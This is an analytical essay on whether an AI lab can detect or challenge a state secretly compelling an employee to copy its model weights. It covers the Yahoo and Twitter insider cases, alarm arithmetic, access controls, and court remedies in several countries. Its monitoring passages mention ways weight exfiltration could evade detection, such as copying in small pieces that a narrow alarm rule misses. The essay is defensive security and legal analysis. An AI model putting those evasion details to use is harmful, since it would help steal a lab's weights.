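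Government officials gave the New York Times a less dramatic account, which CBS News' *Reports of Yahoo-FBI cooperation raise many questions* relays. They said Yahoo only modified an existing email security program so that it also looked for a digital "signature" linked to a foreign terrorist group. Former employees replied to The Intercept and Motherboard that the security team wouldn't have noticed a small change to an existing filter. That is a good argument if the team did raise the alarm, but the evidence that it did also comes from unnamed former staff.

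IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, collected other doubts. The security researcher Robert Graham complained that the story was full of "mangled details". Declan McCullagh, a former journalist, suggested that the government had supplied classified signatures of malicious software, and that Yahoo had bypassed its security staff because few of them had clearances. EFF argued that the public needed to see the order because the reports about it differed so much.

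The disagreement matters for the fifth premise. If Reuters was right, the compelled work stood out because it was a new program that nobody had reviewed. If the officials were right, an engineer could carry out an order by adding one item to the list of things a company's software already searches for, and a security team would have very little to notice.

On either account, Yahoo's leaders knew about the order. The case therefore shows that a security team can detect compelled work, but not that a company can catch a lone employee secretly helping a state. The team also guessed the wrong cause, and could learn the real one inside Yahoo only because managers already knew it. If officials had ordered a single engineer to install the program, nobody in management could have told Stamos about the order, but that engineer would also have found it much harder to make the ticket disappear.

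Such an order is legally conceivable. According to the October report, the Yahoo order came under Title I of FISA and was not a section 702 directive. Title I lets the surveillance court direct a "specified person" to help.

### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

In 2014 and 2015, Saudi officials obtained private data about Twitter users without any legal order, by recruiting two of the company's employees. Ahmad Abouammo handled partnerships with media and celebrities in the Middle East. Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the site running. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Letitia Wu swore that neither man needed users' private information for his job, and that looking at it was a reportable breach of Twitter's policies.

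Abouammo met a Saudi official in London in December 2014 and received a luxury watch. A week later he looked up the email address of a prominent critic of the Saudi royal family, and he did so six more times by late February. That month the official wired $100,000 to one of Abouammo's relatives in Lebanon. A jury later convicted Abouammo of acting as a foreign agent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his separate conviction for falsifying an invoice. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) explains that prosecutors had brought that charge in the wrong place.

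The complaint alleges that Alzabarah accessed the data of more than 6,000 users between May and November 2015, according to a passage that Brewminate reproduces. Twitter seems to have learned about him from outsiders. Engadget (2018), summarising a New York Times report, says that Western officials warned the company late in 2015 that he had agreed to spy on several accounts. PBS says that Western intelligence officials discovered his Saudi ties. Neither outlet names the FBI, which people often credit with the warning.

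Accounts of his departure conflict as well. Engadget says Twitter suspended him, found no evidence that he had given data to the Saudis, and fired him in December. According to Security Magazine, the complaint says managers confronted him about his access, and he left the country the next day and resigned by email on the way. Wu's affidavit fits the second version, since it says he lived in California until 3 December 2015.

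Wu could list the dates on which Abouammo had looked up particular accounts, so records of his activity evidently survived. Twitter had difficulty noticing that they mattered. After December 2015, it restricted access to user information to staff whose duties required it.

A company might recognise a state's involvement by comparing the government requests it has received with its access logs. According to the complaint, the accounts that Alzabarah opened included at least 33 for which Saudi police had submitted emergency requests for data, and this comparison could have revealed the overlap. An AI lab could make the same comparison for users' chats, but it wouldn't help with weights, because governments don't normally request those the way they request a user's data.

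Even that overlap wouldn't have shown whether Alzabarah was bribed, threatened or legally bound. As in the Zoom case, prosecutors treated the employees as willing agents. Western governments also wanted Twitter to know about Saudi spies, whereas a government that has secretly compelled an engineer has no such reason to warn her employer.

### An alarm and an engineer who won't explain

Suppose a lab's monitoring system blocks a large transfer to an outside machine from the storage that holds the lab's model weights. The transfer came from an engineer's account. When her manager asks about it, she says she would rather not discuss it.

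She may have made a mistake, such as typing the wrong destination. She may be stealing the files for herself or a competitor, somebody may have bribed or threatened her, or a state may have compelled her. An intruder may have used her password, though she would then have good reason to say so.

A mistake is the easiest of these causes to check. The lab can see whether the transfer matches a task she was working on, and most people who make an embarrassing error will eventually admit it. The other causes can leave identical records. A thief might split the file into small pieces and work at night, but so might an engineer whom officers have told to be discreet. A sudden payment would point to bribery, but an employer can't see its staff's bank accounts. In Abouammo's case, the FBI traced the money.

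False alarms make the cause even harder to guess. AI labs don't appear to publish how often their alarms go off or how many are false, so any calculation rests on assumptions. Suppose 200 people have access to weights and each sets off a false alarm once every two years, making 100 false alarms a year. If a state compels somebody to copy weights once every eight years, and the system catches it every time, compulsion accounts for about one alarm in 800.

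A narrower rule, which sets off the alarm only when a complete set of weights leaves without an approved request, would do better. It might produce one false alarm a year. Compulsion would then account for about one alarm in nine, or a smaller share once thefts and bribes are included. But the rule would miss an engineer who copied the weights in pieces.

The fifth premise is therefore mostly true as worded. With good monitoring, a lab can learn that something is wrong, and sometimes that a state is probably interested, but it can rarely establish that the employee was acting under orders.

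### What the lab may ask her

An investigator who knows of no secret order discloses nothing by asking questions. He can ask the engineer what she copied, where it is now and who approved the transfer. If she is under a British warrant, she may be unable to answer even these questions, because the steps she took to carry it out are as secret as the warrant. Her safest reply is to ask for her own lawyer. The lab should agree to this whenever anyone asks, so that the request doesn't single out people under orders.

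Asking an employee whether a government ordered her to copy the files is riskier, for both her and the investigator, than asking whether she copied them. In England, the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to encourage someone to commit a crime, and Australia's Criminal Code has a similar incitement offence. A routine question probably wouldn't count, particularly if the investigator adds that she needn't answer where the law forbids it. He would be at greater legal risk if he already suspected a warrant and threatened to dismiss her unless she talked about it.

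He should also secure the logs and the engineer's devices before he interviews her, because there may be little time afterwards. Alzabarah left the day after his managers confronted him.

### When the inquiry itself could break the law

In Britain, once somebody mentions an order to the investigator, he comes under the same duty of secrecy as the engineer. Before that, he could lawfully tell the board that she had copied the weights and wouldn't say why. If she then tells him about an equipment interference warrant, he could go to prison for knowingly passing on that explanation without authority. He has a better claim than she does to consult the lab's lawyers, because he is plainly acting for the lab.

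Australian investigators should be careful even about taking notes, because the offence that protects computer access warrants covers using and recording the information as well as communicating it. Writing down the engineer's answer might be a crime. In the United States, an investigator who hears about a FISA order should end the interview and find a lawyer who can get a security clearance.

China's Criminal Law punishes people who pry into state secrets or intelligence for an organisation abroad, as well as those who supply them. If a parent company in California sent someone to ask an engineer in Beijing about her dealings with state security, both the engineer and the questioner could be in danger. It would be safer to have staff in California restrict her access without asking about those dealings.

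An inquiry can also accidentally disrupt a lawful investigation. Suppose the FBI suspects the engineer's colleague of spying, and she copied his drive because a court ordered her to help. An email asking the whole team about the transfer would warn him. The lab probably wouldn't be guilty of obstruction, which generally requires intent, but it should still keep the inquiry small because a thief might be on the same team.

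### Taking away her access

The lab can normally withdraw the engineer's access to weights straight away, because the company controls that access and removing it reveals nothing about any order. Suspending her is a bigger step. In Britain, the code of practice from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, says a paid suspension should be as brief as possible and the employer should make clear that it isn't disciplinary. Moving her to work that doesn't involve weights protects the files as well as suspending her would.

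The lab's reason for restricting the engineer's access matters. A lab that doesn't know about an order can hardly intend to obstruct it. But if its managers knew that a court had validly ordered her to help and locked her out to stop her, prosecutors could treat that as obstruction.

The restriction may even help her. If officers ask why she hasn't delivered the files, she can truthfully say that she no longer has access. Courts generally don't punish people for failing to do something impossible, provided they didn't make it impossible themselves.

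### Stopping the copy without learning the cause

Security controls respond to what an account does, whatever the reason. A limit on outgoing data slows a compelled engineer as much as a bribed one. If two people must approve a transfer, officials have to compel, recruit or deceive a second employee. The more people they need, the more sense it makes to approach the company itself.

These controls only work if the engineer can't switch them off or edit their records. A lab can copy its logs to a system that nobody with access to model weights can alter. It can also send serious alerts to two people in different departments, so that one person can't quietly dismiss them.

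After a lab blocks a transfer, the officials behind it may give up, try another employee or serve the demand on the lab itself. If they serve the lab, somebody at the company learns of the demand, and the first premise fails. If they give up, the lab keeps its weights and may never learn that a state tried to get them.

A lab that can't explain a blocked transfer can report it as a suspected theft. If a foreign state is responsible, the FBI may know more than the lab does. If the FBI is behind the order, its agents must either let colleagues investigate a person who is helping the bureau or ask somebody at the lab to drop the matter. Such a request would nearly confirm the order, though the person asked would probably be barred from telling anyone. A lack of interest from the police would be much weaker evidence, because they decline to pursue many reports.

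These measures work only on files and systems. The lab could restrict who learns about an important discovery, but once the engineer knows it by heart, no access log will show that she has explained it to officers.

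## Court challenges: by the person ordered, by the company, and on mere suspicion

A lab that finds an unexplained copy of its weights, or fears that one exists, might ask a judge whether a state is responsible. The sixth premise of the pessimistic argument is that no court will reveal the order. Courts have publicly confirmed secret orders, but the best-known cases came from people or companies that had received the order. An employer that only suspects an order is in a much weaker position because it has no document to challenge.

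### Nicholas Merrill's eleven years

In February 2004 an FBI agent handed Nicholas Merrill, who owned and ran Calyx, a small internet company in New York, a national security letter demanding records about one of its customers. The letter came with a gag order, which at the time had no stated exceptions. In *A Decade-Old Gag Order, Lifted*, Jaffer (2015), who represented Merrill, recalls that Merrill wondered whether he was violating the order just by asking for legal advice.

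Merrill sued as "John Doe". In September 2004 Judge Victor Marrero ruled that both the power to demand records and the gag were unconstitutional. NYCLU, one of the civil liberties groups that represented Merrill, writes in its case summary *Doe v. Holder* that the judge was concerned that the law coerced recipients because it didn't explicitly let them consult a lawyer. Congress amended the law in 2006, and Marrero struck down the new version in 2007.

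The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The court's opinion, written by Newman (2008) in *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey*, held that the government must go to court to defend a gag if the recipient objects. Newman suggested giving the recipient about ten days to object, the government 30 days to apply to a court, and the court 60 days to decide. The amended law had required judges to treat a senior official's warning about national security as conclusive unless it was made in bad faith. The Second Circuit struck down that rule and required the government to show a good reason for secrecy.

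That test is easier for the government to pass than it sounds. Newman added that a reasonable likelihood of harm would "virtually always outweigh" a recipient's interest in revealing the letter. Marrero upheld the gag when the case returned to him in 2009.

Merrill gradually won the right to speak. In 2010 the government agreed that he could identify himself, and in 2014 that he could name the person the FBI had been investigating. The gag still covered much of the list of records the FBI had requested, so he sued again. Marrero (2015) found in *Decision and Order* that there was no good reason to keep the rest of the list secret, and the gag ended that November. Just Security called the ruling the first to fully invalidate a gag on a national security letter.

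Merrill owned the company, so he had no employer to keep the order secret from. But his case, which took eleven years, shows how slow a court challenge can be. If an engineer had to wait that long to tell her lab that a state wanted its model weights, the weights would be worthless by then.

### Could an employee sue without her employer knowing?

Congress wrote the main parts of the Second Circuit's decision into 18 U.S.C. 3511 in 2015. The recipient of a national security letter can now either petition a court or tell the government that it wants a review. If the recipient tells the government, the government has 30 days to ask a court to keep the gag, which stays in force while the judge decides. The judge must uphold the gag if there is reason to believe that disclosure may cause one of the harms listed in the statute. Recipients who lose no longer have to wait a year before they try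 again.

A challenge to the whole scheme would probably fail in California. In 2013 a San Francisco judge struck down the older law in a case brought by CREDO Mobile, a phone company. But in 2017 the Ninth Circuit upheld the 2015 version against CREDO and Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company. The court reasoned that the FBI must justify each gag individually and that judges can make it do so again at intervals. The court upheld the scheme again in 2022. An engineer would therefore do better to challenge the gag on her own letter than the law itself.

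She could probably bring this challenge without her employer finding out. Section 3511 requires the court to close hearings and seal papers as far as necessary to protect the secret, and she could sue under a pseudonym with her own lawyer. The government might argue that the letter's real recipient is the lab, in which case the lab's lawyers should have been told anyway. A court's mistake could also expose her. In 2005 reporters identified an anonymous Connecticut library organisation that was fighting a letter, because its name had been left in court records by mistake.

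An engineer could also ask for much less than Merrill wanted. The statute lets the judge set "conditions appropriate to the circumstances", so she could seek permission to tell only the lab's head of security. The FBI would find it harder to explain why telling one discreet person is dangerous than why telling the public is. But winning would help her only against this power, which can't be used to obtain the lab's weights.

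Secrecy is much stricter in the surveillance court, which hears challenges to section 702 directives. When Yahoo lost its challenge in 2008, the appeals court for surveillance cases left the company's name out of the decision it published the next year, and the public learned that the company was Yahoo only in 2013. In Britain, an engineer can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can hear the case in private.

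None of these courts would tell her employer. If she won, she would be free to tell the lab herself, but she might prefer not to. The sixth premise is therefore close to true when the person ordered brings the case, even if the court rules against the government.

### Apple's fight over a notice it already had

Apple's case against the Home Secretary tests how far a court will let a government go in refusing to confirm or deny that a secret measure exists. It can't show how an employer might discover a secret order, because Apple knew about its order throughout.

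Apple sued in early 2025 over the British government's power to issue technical capability notices. The Home Secretary wanted to keep the claim's existence secret and on 5 March asked the tribunal not to list the hearing publicly. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the judges, Singh and Johnson (2025), replied that a hearing held entirely in secret would be "a truly extraordinary step". They published the date, the case number and their own names, but did not name Apple. Ten media organisations and several campaign groups then wrote to the tribunal to argue for openness.

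On 7 April the tribunal disclosed who was suing whom and over which power, but not whether Apple had received a notice. Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders to be heard* describes the tribunal's subsequent plan to hear the case on "assumed facts", so that the lawyers could argue in public without official confirmation that the order existed. Privacy International, a campaign group with its own claim, complained that this forced everyone to maintain a fiction.

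That hearing never took place for Apple. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had dropped its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that ministers had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, says the new order applied only to Apple's British customers, but gives July as the month it was issued.

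### Open, private and closed sessions

On 17 September 2026 the tribunal heard arguments about whether it could confirm the notice. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, describe three sessions:

- an open session, which the public could attend;
- a private session, which excluded Privacy International and the other campaigners but not Apple;
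- a closed session, which excluded Apple as well.

Jason Beer, a barrister appointed to help the tribunal, argued for the excluded parties' interests. The judges wrote three judgments and published only the open one, on 19 November. Apple therefore doesn't know everything the government told the tribunal about the case.

The government began with a strong legal position. The rules forbid the tribunal to disclose anything that would harm national security. In 2025 Singh and Johnson had said they were bound to accept the minister's assessment of the harm unless it was irrational or otherwise legally flawed.

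The government lost because its evidence was poor. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) reports that the government's witness said ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" any notice, but The Times and the Financial Times had attributed their stories to people inside the government. The Home Office replied that it had investigated and found no source, but gave no details. It also offered no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done any harm, although it had predicted harm.

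According to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), the judges inferred that the government had authorised the press briefings. The government had also allowed Apple to brief senior American officials. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted that anyone could find out about the notice from Google's chatbot. They concluded that confirming the notice's existence would not damage national security, and confirmed it.

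The notice's contents remain secret. The judges accepted that publishing everything would be harmful, but not that every detail must stay hidden, and they will decide later what can come out. They haven't ruled on whether the notice is lawful. A full hearing should take place in the first half of 2027, and the tribunal can decide two of Apple's five arguments entirely in public. These concern whether the power extends to interception outside the UK and whether ministers can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

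### Why the Apple ruling helps an uninformed employer so little

The tribunal confirmed a fact that newspapers had reported for almost two years. If two officers showed a warrant to an engineer at her home, nobody would have reported it, so the government could argue far more convincingly that secrecy still mattered.

How much secrecy an order deserves also depends on its type. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) cites the security lecturer Andrew Dwyer, who argued that a notice affecting millions of people is unlike a live operation and deserves less secrecy. His argument is persuasive for Apple's notice, but by the same reasoning, a warrant aimed at one lab's servers deserves more secrecy.

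Martin also points out that the government can withdraw or settle a case to avoid confirming an order. If it withdrew an engineer's warrant for that reason, the lab would keep its weights and might never learn that they had been at risk.

People who have no case of their own can expect even less. In February 2026, Britain's information regulator rejected a complaint from somebody who had asked for information about Apple's notice (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). It held that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it held any such information. Nine months later, the tribunal confirmed that the notice existed.

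### American courts want more than a suspicion

A federal court will hear a case only from someone with standing, which means a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged section 702 because they believed the government would collect their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing. It said a future injury must be "certainly impending", and the injury they feared depended on a chain of guesses about what officials and judges would do.

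The claimants had also spent money on precautions, such as flying abroad to talk in person. The court held that people can't create standing by paying to avoid a harm that is only hypothetical. A worried lab therefore couldn't establish standing by citing the cost of its new security measures.

A lab whose logs show that something was actually copied is in a better position than the claimants in Clapper, because its injury has already happened. But it still has to connect the government to that injury, which it can rarely do with logs alone. Under Ashcroft v. Iqbal (2009), judges must dismiss a complaint if its account of the facts is possible but not plausible. An odd transfer alone would probably not make government involvement plausible, but it might if a witness had seen the engineer with FBI agents shortly before.

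The most damaging part of Clapper for an employer is a footnote in which the court rejected a suggestion, made at the hearing, that the government could tell the judge privately whether it was monitoring the claimants. The court said a terrorist could then find out whether he was under surveillance just by suing, because the judge's next decision would reveal the answer. A lab that sues to find out whether the state has compelled its engineer is asking for the same kind of answer.

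Even a plausible case can fail because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if revealing it would endanger national security. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, sued the National Security Agency in 2015 over its collection of internet traffic. An appeals court ruled in 2017 that Wikimedia had made a plausible case that the agency was copying its communications. In 2021 the same court ended the case because the agency couldn't defend itself without revealing secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

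Publicity doesn't necessarily defeat the state secrets privilege. In United States v. Zubaydah (2022), a Guantánamo prisoner wanted evidence from two former CIA contractors about a secret prison in Poland. Journalists had written about the prison for years, and the European Court of Human Rights had found that it existed. The Supreme Court still let the government refuse to confirm the prison's existence, mainly because confirmation could damage trust between the CIA and foreign agencies. A British tribunal treated widespread publicity as a reason to confirm Apple's notice, but an American court might not do the same.

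A lab could try to assert its own right to hear what the engineer has to say. American courts have let news organisations challenge gags on people who were willing to talk to them. But the lab would have to show that somebody was gagged and wanted to speak, and it doesn't know either.

### Britain's tribunal accepts suspicions but rarely answers them

It is much easier to bring a claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Any person or company that believes an intelligence agency has interfered with their property or communications can complain. The tribunal has said that a claimant must be potentially at risk of such interference, which a leading AI lab could easily show. The lab doesn't need evidence of interference, because the tribunal can require the agencies to hand over their records. The lab normally has to complain within a year of the events.

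If the tribunal doesn't find in the lab's favour, the law lets it say only that it has made no determination in the lab's favour. The lab would therefore get the same answer whether nothing had happened or an engineer had copied its weights under a valid warrant. It would learn that a warrant existed only if the agency had acted unlawfully in some way.

A rough calculation shows how uninformative this reply is. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 10% chance that an agency has used an engineer against it, and that one such operation in ten is unlawful. If the tribunal always finds the unlawful ones, a reply of "no determination" means that the chance is now:

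(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) = 0.09 ÷ 0.99, or about 9.1%

The lab is barely wiser, and the agency now knows that the lab is suspicious.

A small legal error by an agency can still expose a secret operation. In 2015 the tribunal told Amnesty International and the Legal Resources Centre, a South African group, that GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, had intercepted their communications. It found the interception lawful, but found that GCHQ had kept Amnesty's messages too long and hadn't followed its own procedure when it selected the Legal Resources Centre's messages for examination. Neither group could have proved the interception when it sued. A lab could benefit from a similar mistake, for example if an agency kept a copy of the lab's weights after it should have deleted them.

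The Investigatory Powers Commissioner must also tell a person about a serious error that affected them, if the Commissioner considers it in the public interest. A lab might therefore learn of an unlawful operation without having complained. The sixth premise is too absolute for Britain, but the exceptions pose little risk to an agency that keeps to the law.

### Complaints and lawsuits in Australia

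Australian courts can review whether an official acted lawfully, but Parliament has excluded notices under Part 15 from the simpler procedure that people use to challenge most federal decisions. A lab would instead have to rely on the Federal Court's general power to review federal officials, or on the High Court's constitutional power to do the same.

Both options suit a lab that has received a notice. A lab that only suspects an engineer has been given an order must still say which decision it is challenging, and Australian judges don't normally let claimants demand documents in the hope of finding a case. The government can also object that producing the documents would harm the public interest. The judge may then read them privately before ruling, so the court might learn of the engineer's order without the lab finding out.

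Complaining is easier than going to court, because the lab doesn't have to prove anything in advance. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can investigate ASIO, enter its premises and question its staff under oath. The Commonwealth Ombudsman handles complaints about the federal police. But the Inspector-General has to agree the wording of any reply with the agency concerned, so that it doesn't harm security. A lab could expect to hear that the Inspector-General had found no wrongdoing, which is nearly as vague as the British tribunal's reply.

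The Inspector-General can still help the lab without telling it anything. If ASIO lacked the proper authority when it persuaded an engineer to help, an investigation could lead the agency to stop.

### What Chinese law offers on paper

An authority that receives a complaint under Article 27 of China's National Intelligence Law must deal with it promptly and tell the complainant the result. The lab's Beijing subsidiary can also complain, so it has a formal right to an answer. But the authority need only tell it whether an official broke the rules, and Article 14 allows officials to ask for so much that few requests would break them.

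Going to court is less realistic. Under the counter-espionage law, someone who receives a formal penalty or compulsory measure can ask for an official review within 60 days, and can sue if the review fails. These deadlines run from the arrival of a written decision. If an officer asks the engineer for help informally, there is no written decision for her or the subsidiary to appeal.

Chinese law also requires anyone suing the government to give some factual basis for the claim. The subsidiary would have to collect those facts from the engineer, since the parent company could break Chinese law by asking her. The sixth premise is close to true in China, though mostly because no such case would ever reach a court.

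### Suing the engineer

A lab that has evidence of copying could sue the engineer for taking trade secrets instead of suing a government. Standing would not be an obstacle, because the lab knows who copied the files. If she acted under a valid American order, the order is her best defence, but she may not be allowed to mention it. She would have to ask the government to intervene.

The US government has invoked the state secrets privilege in disputes between private parties. Victor Restis, a Greek shipping magnate, sued United Against Nuclear Iran, an American advocacy group, for defamation in 2013. The government joined the case and claimed the privilege without publicly explaining what the group had to do with its secrets. A New York judge dismissed the suit in 2015. Restis never learned what the secret was, although the government's claim had made it public that one existed.

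American law also lets the attorney general end a lawsuit against a person for helping an intelligence agency by certifying, for instance, that the person acted under a surveillance court order or gave no such help at all. If revealing the certificate would harm national security, the judge must not say in the public ruling which ground applied. This resembles the British tribunal's "no determination", but a lab that had sued over copied files without mentioning a government could still infer a government connection from the attorney general's intervention.

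Something similar could happen in Britain. A minister can ask the High Court to consider secret evidence without showing it to one of the parties, even if the government isn't involved in the case. The exceptions to the secrecy duty cover disclosures for legal proceedings, so the engineer's lawyer might be able to tell the judge about her warrant. The judge would probably exclude the lab from that part of the hearing, but the lab would notice the exclusion.

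An official who foresaw this might privately ask the lab to drop the case, as might happen after a report to the FBI. If no government appeared, that would be weaker evidence that the engineer had acted alone, because a foreign state would be unlikely to defend her in an American court.

The lab would need a genuine claim, not just curiosity, and it should consider how the lawsuit would affect the engineer. She might have obeyed a valid order she never wanted, and she would face legal bills and public accusations of theft while the law kept her from explaining herself.
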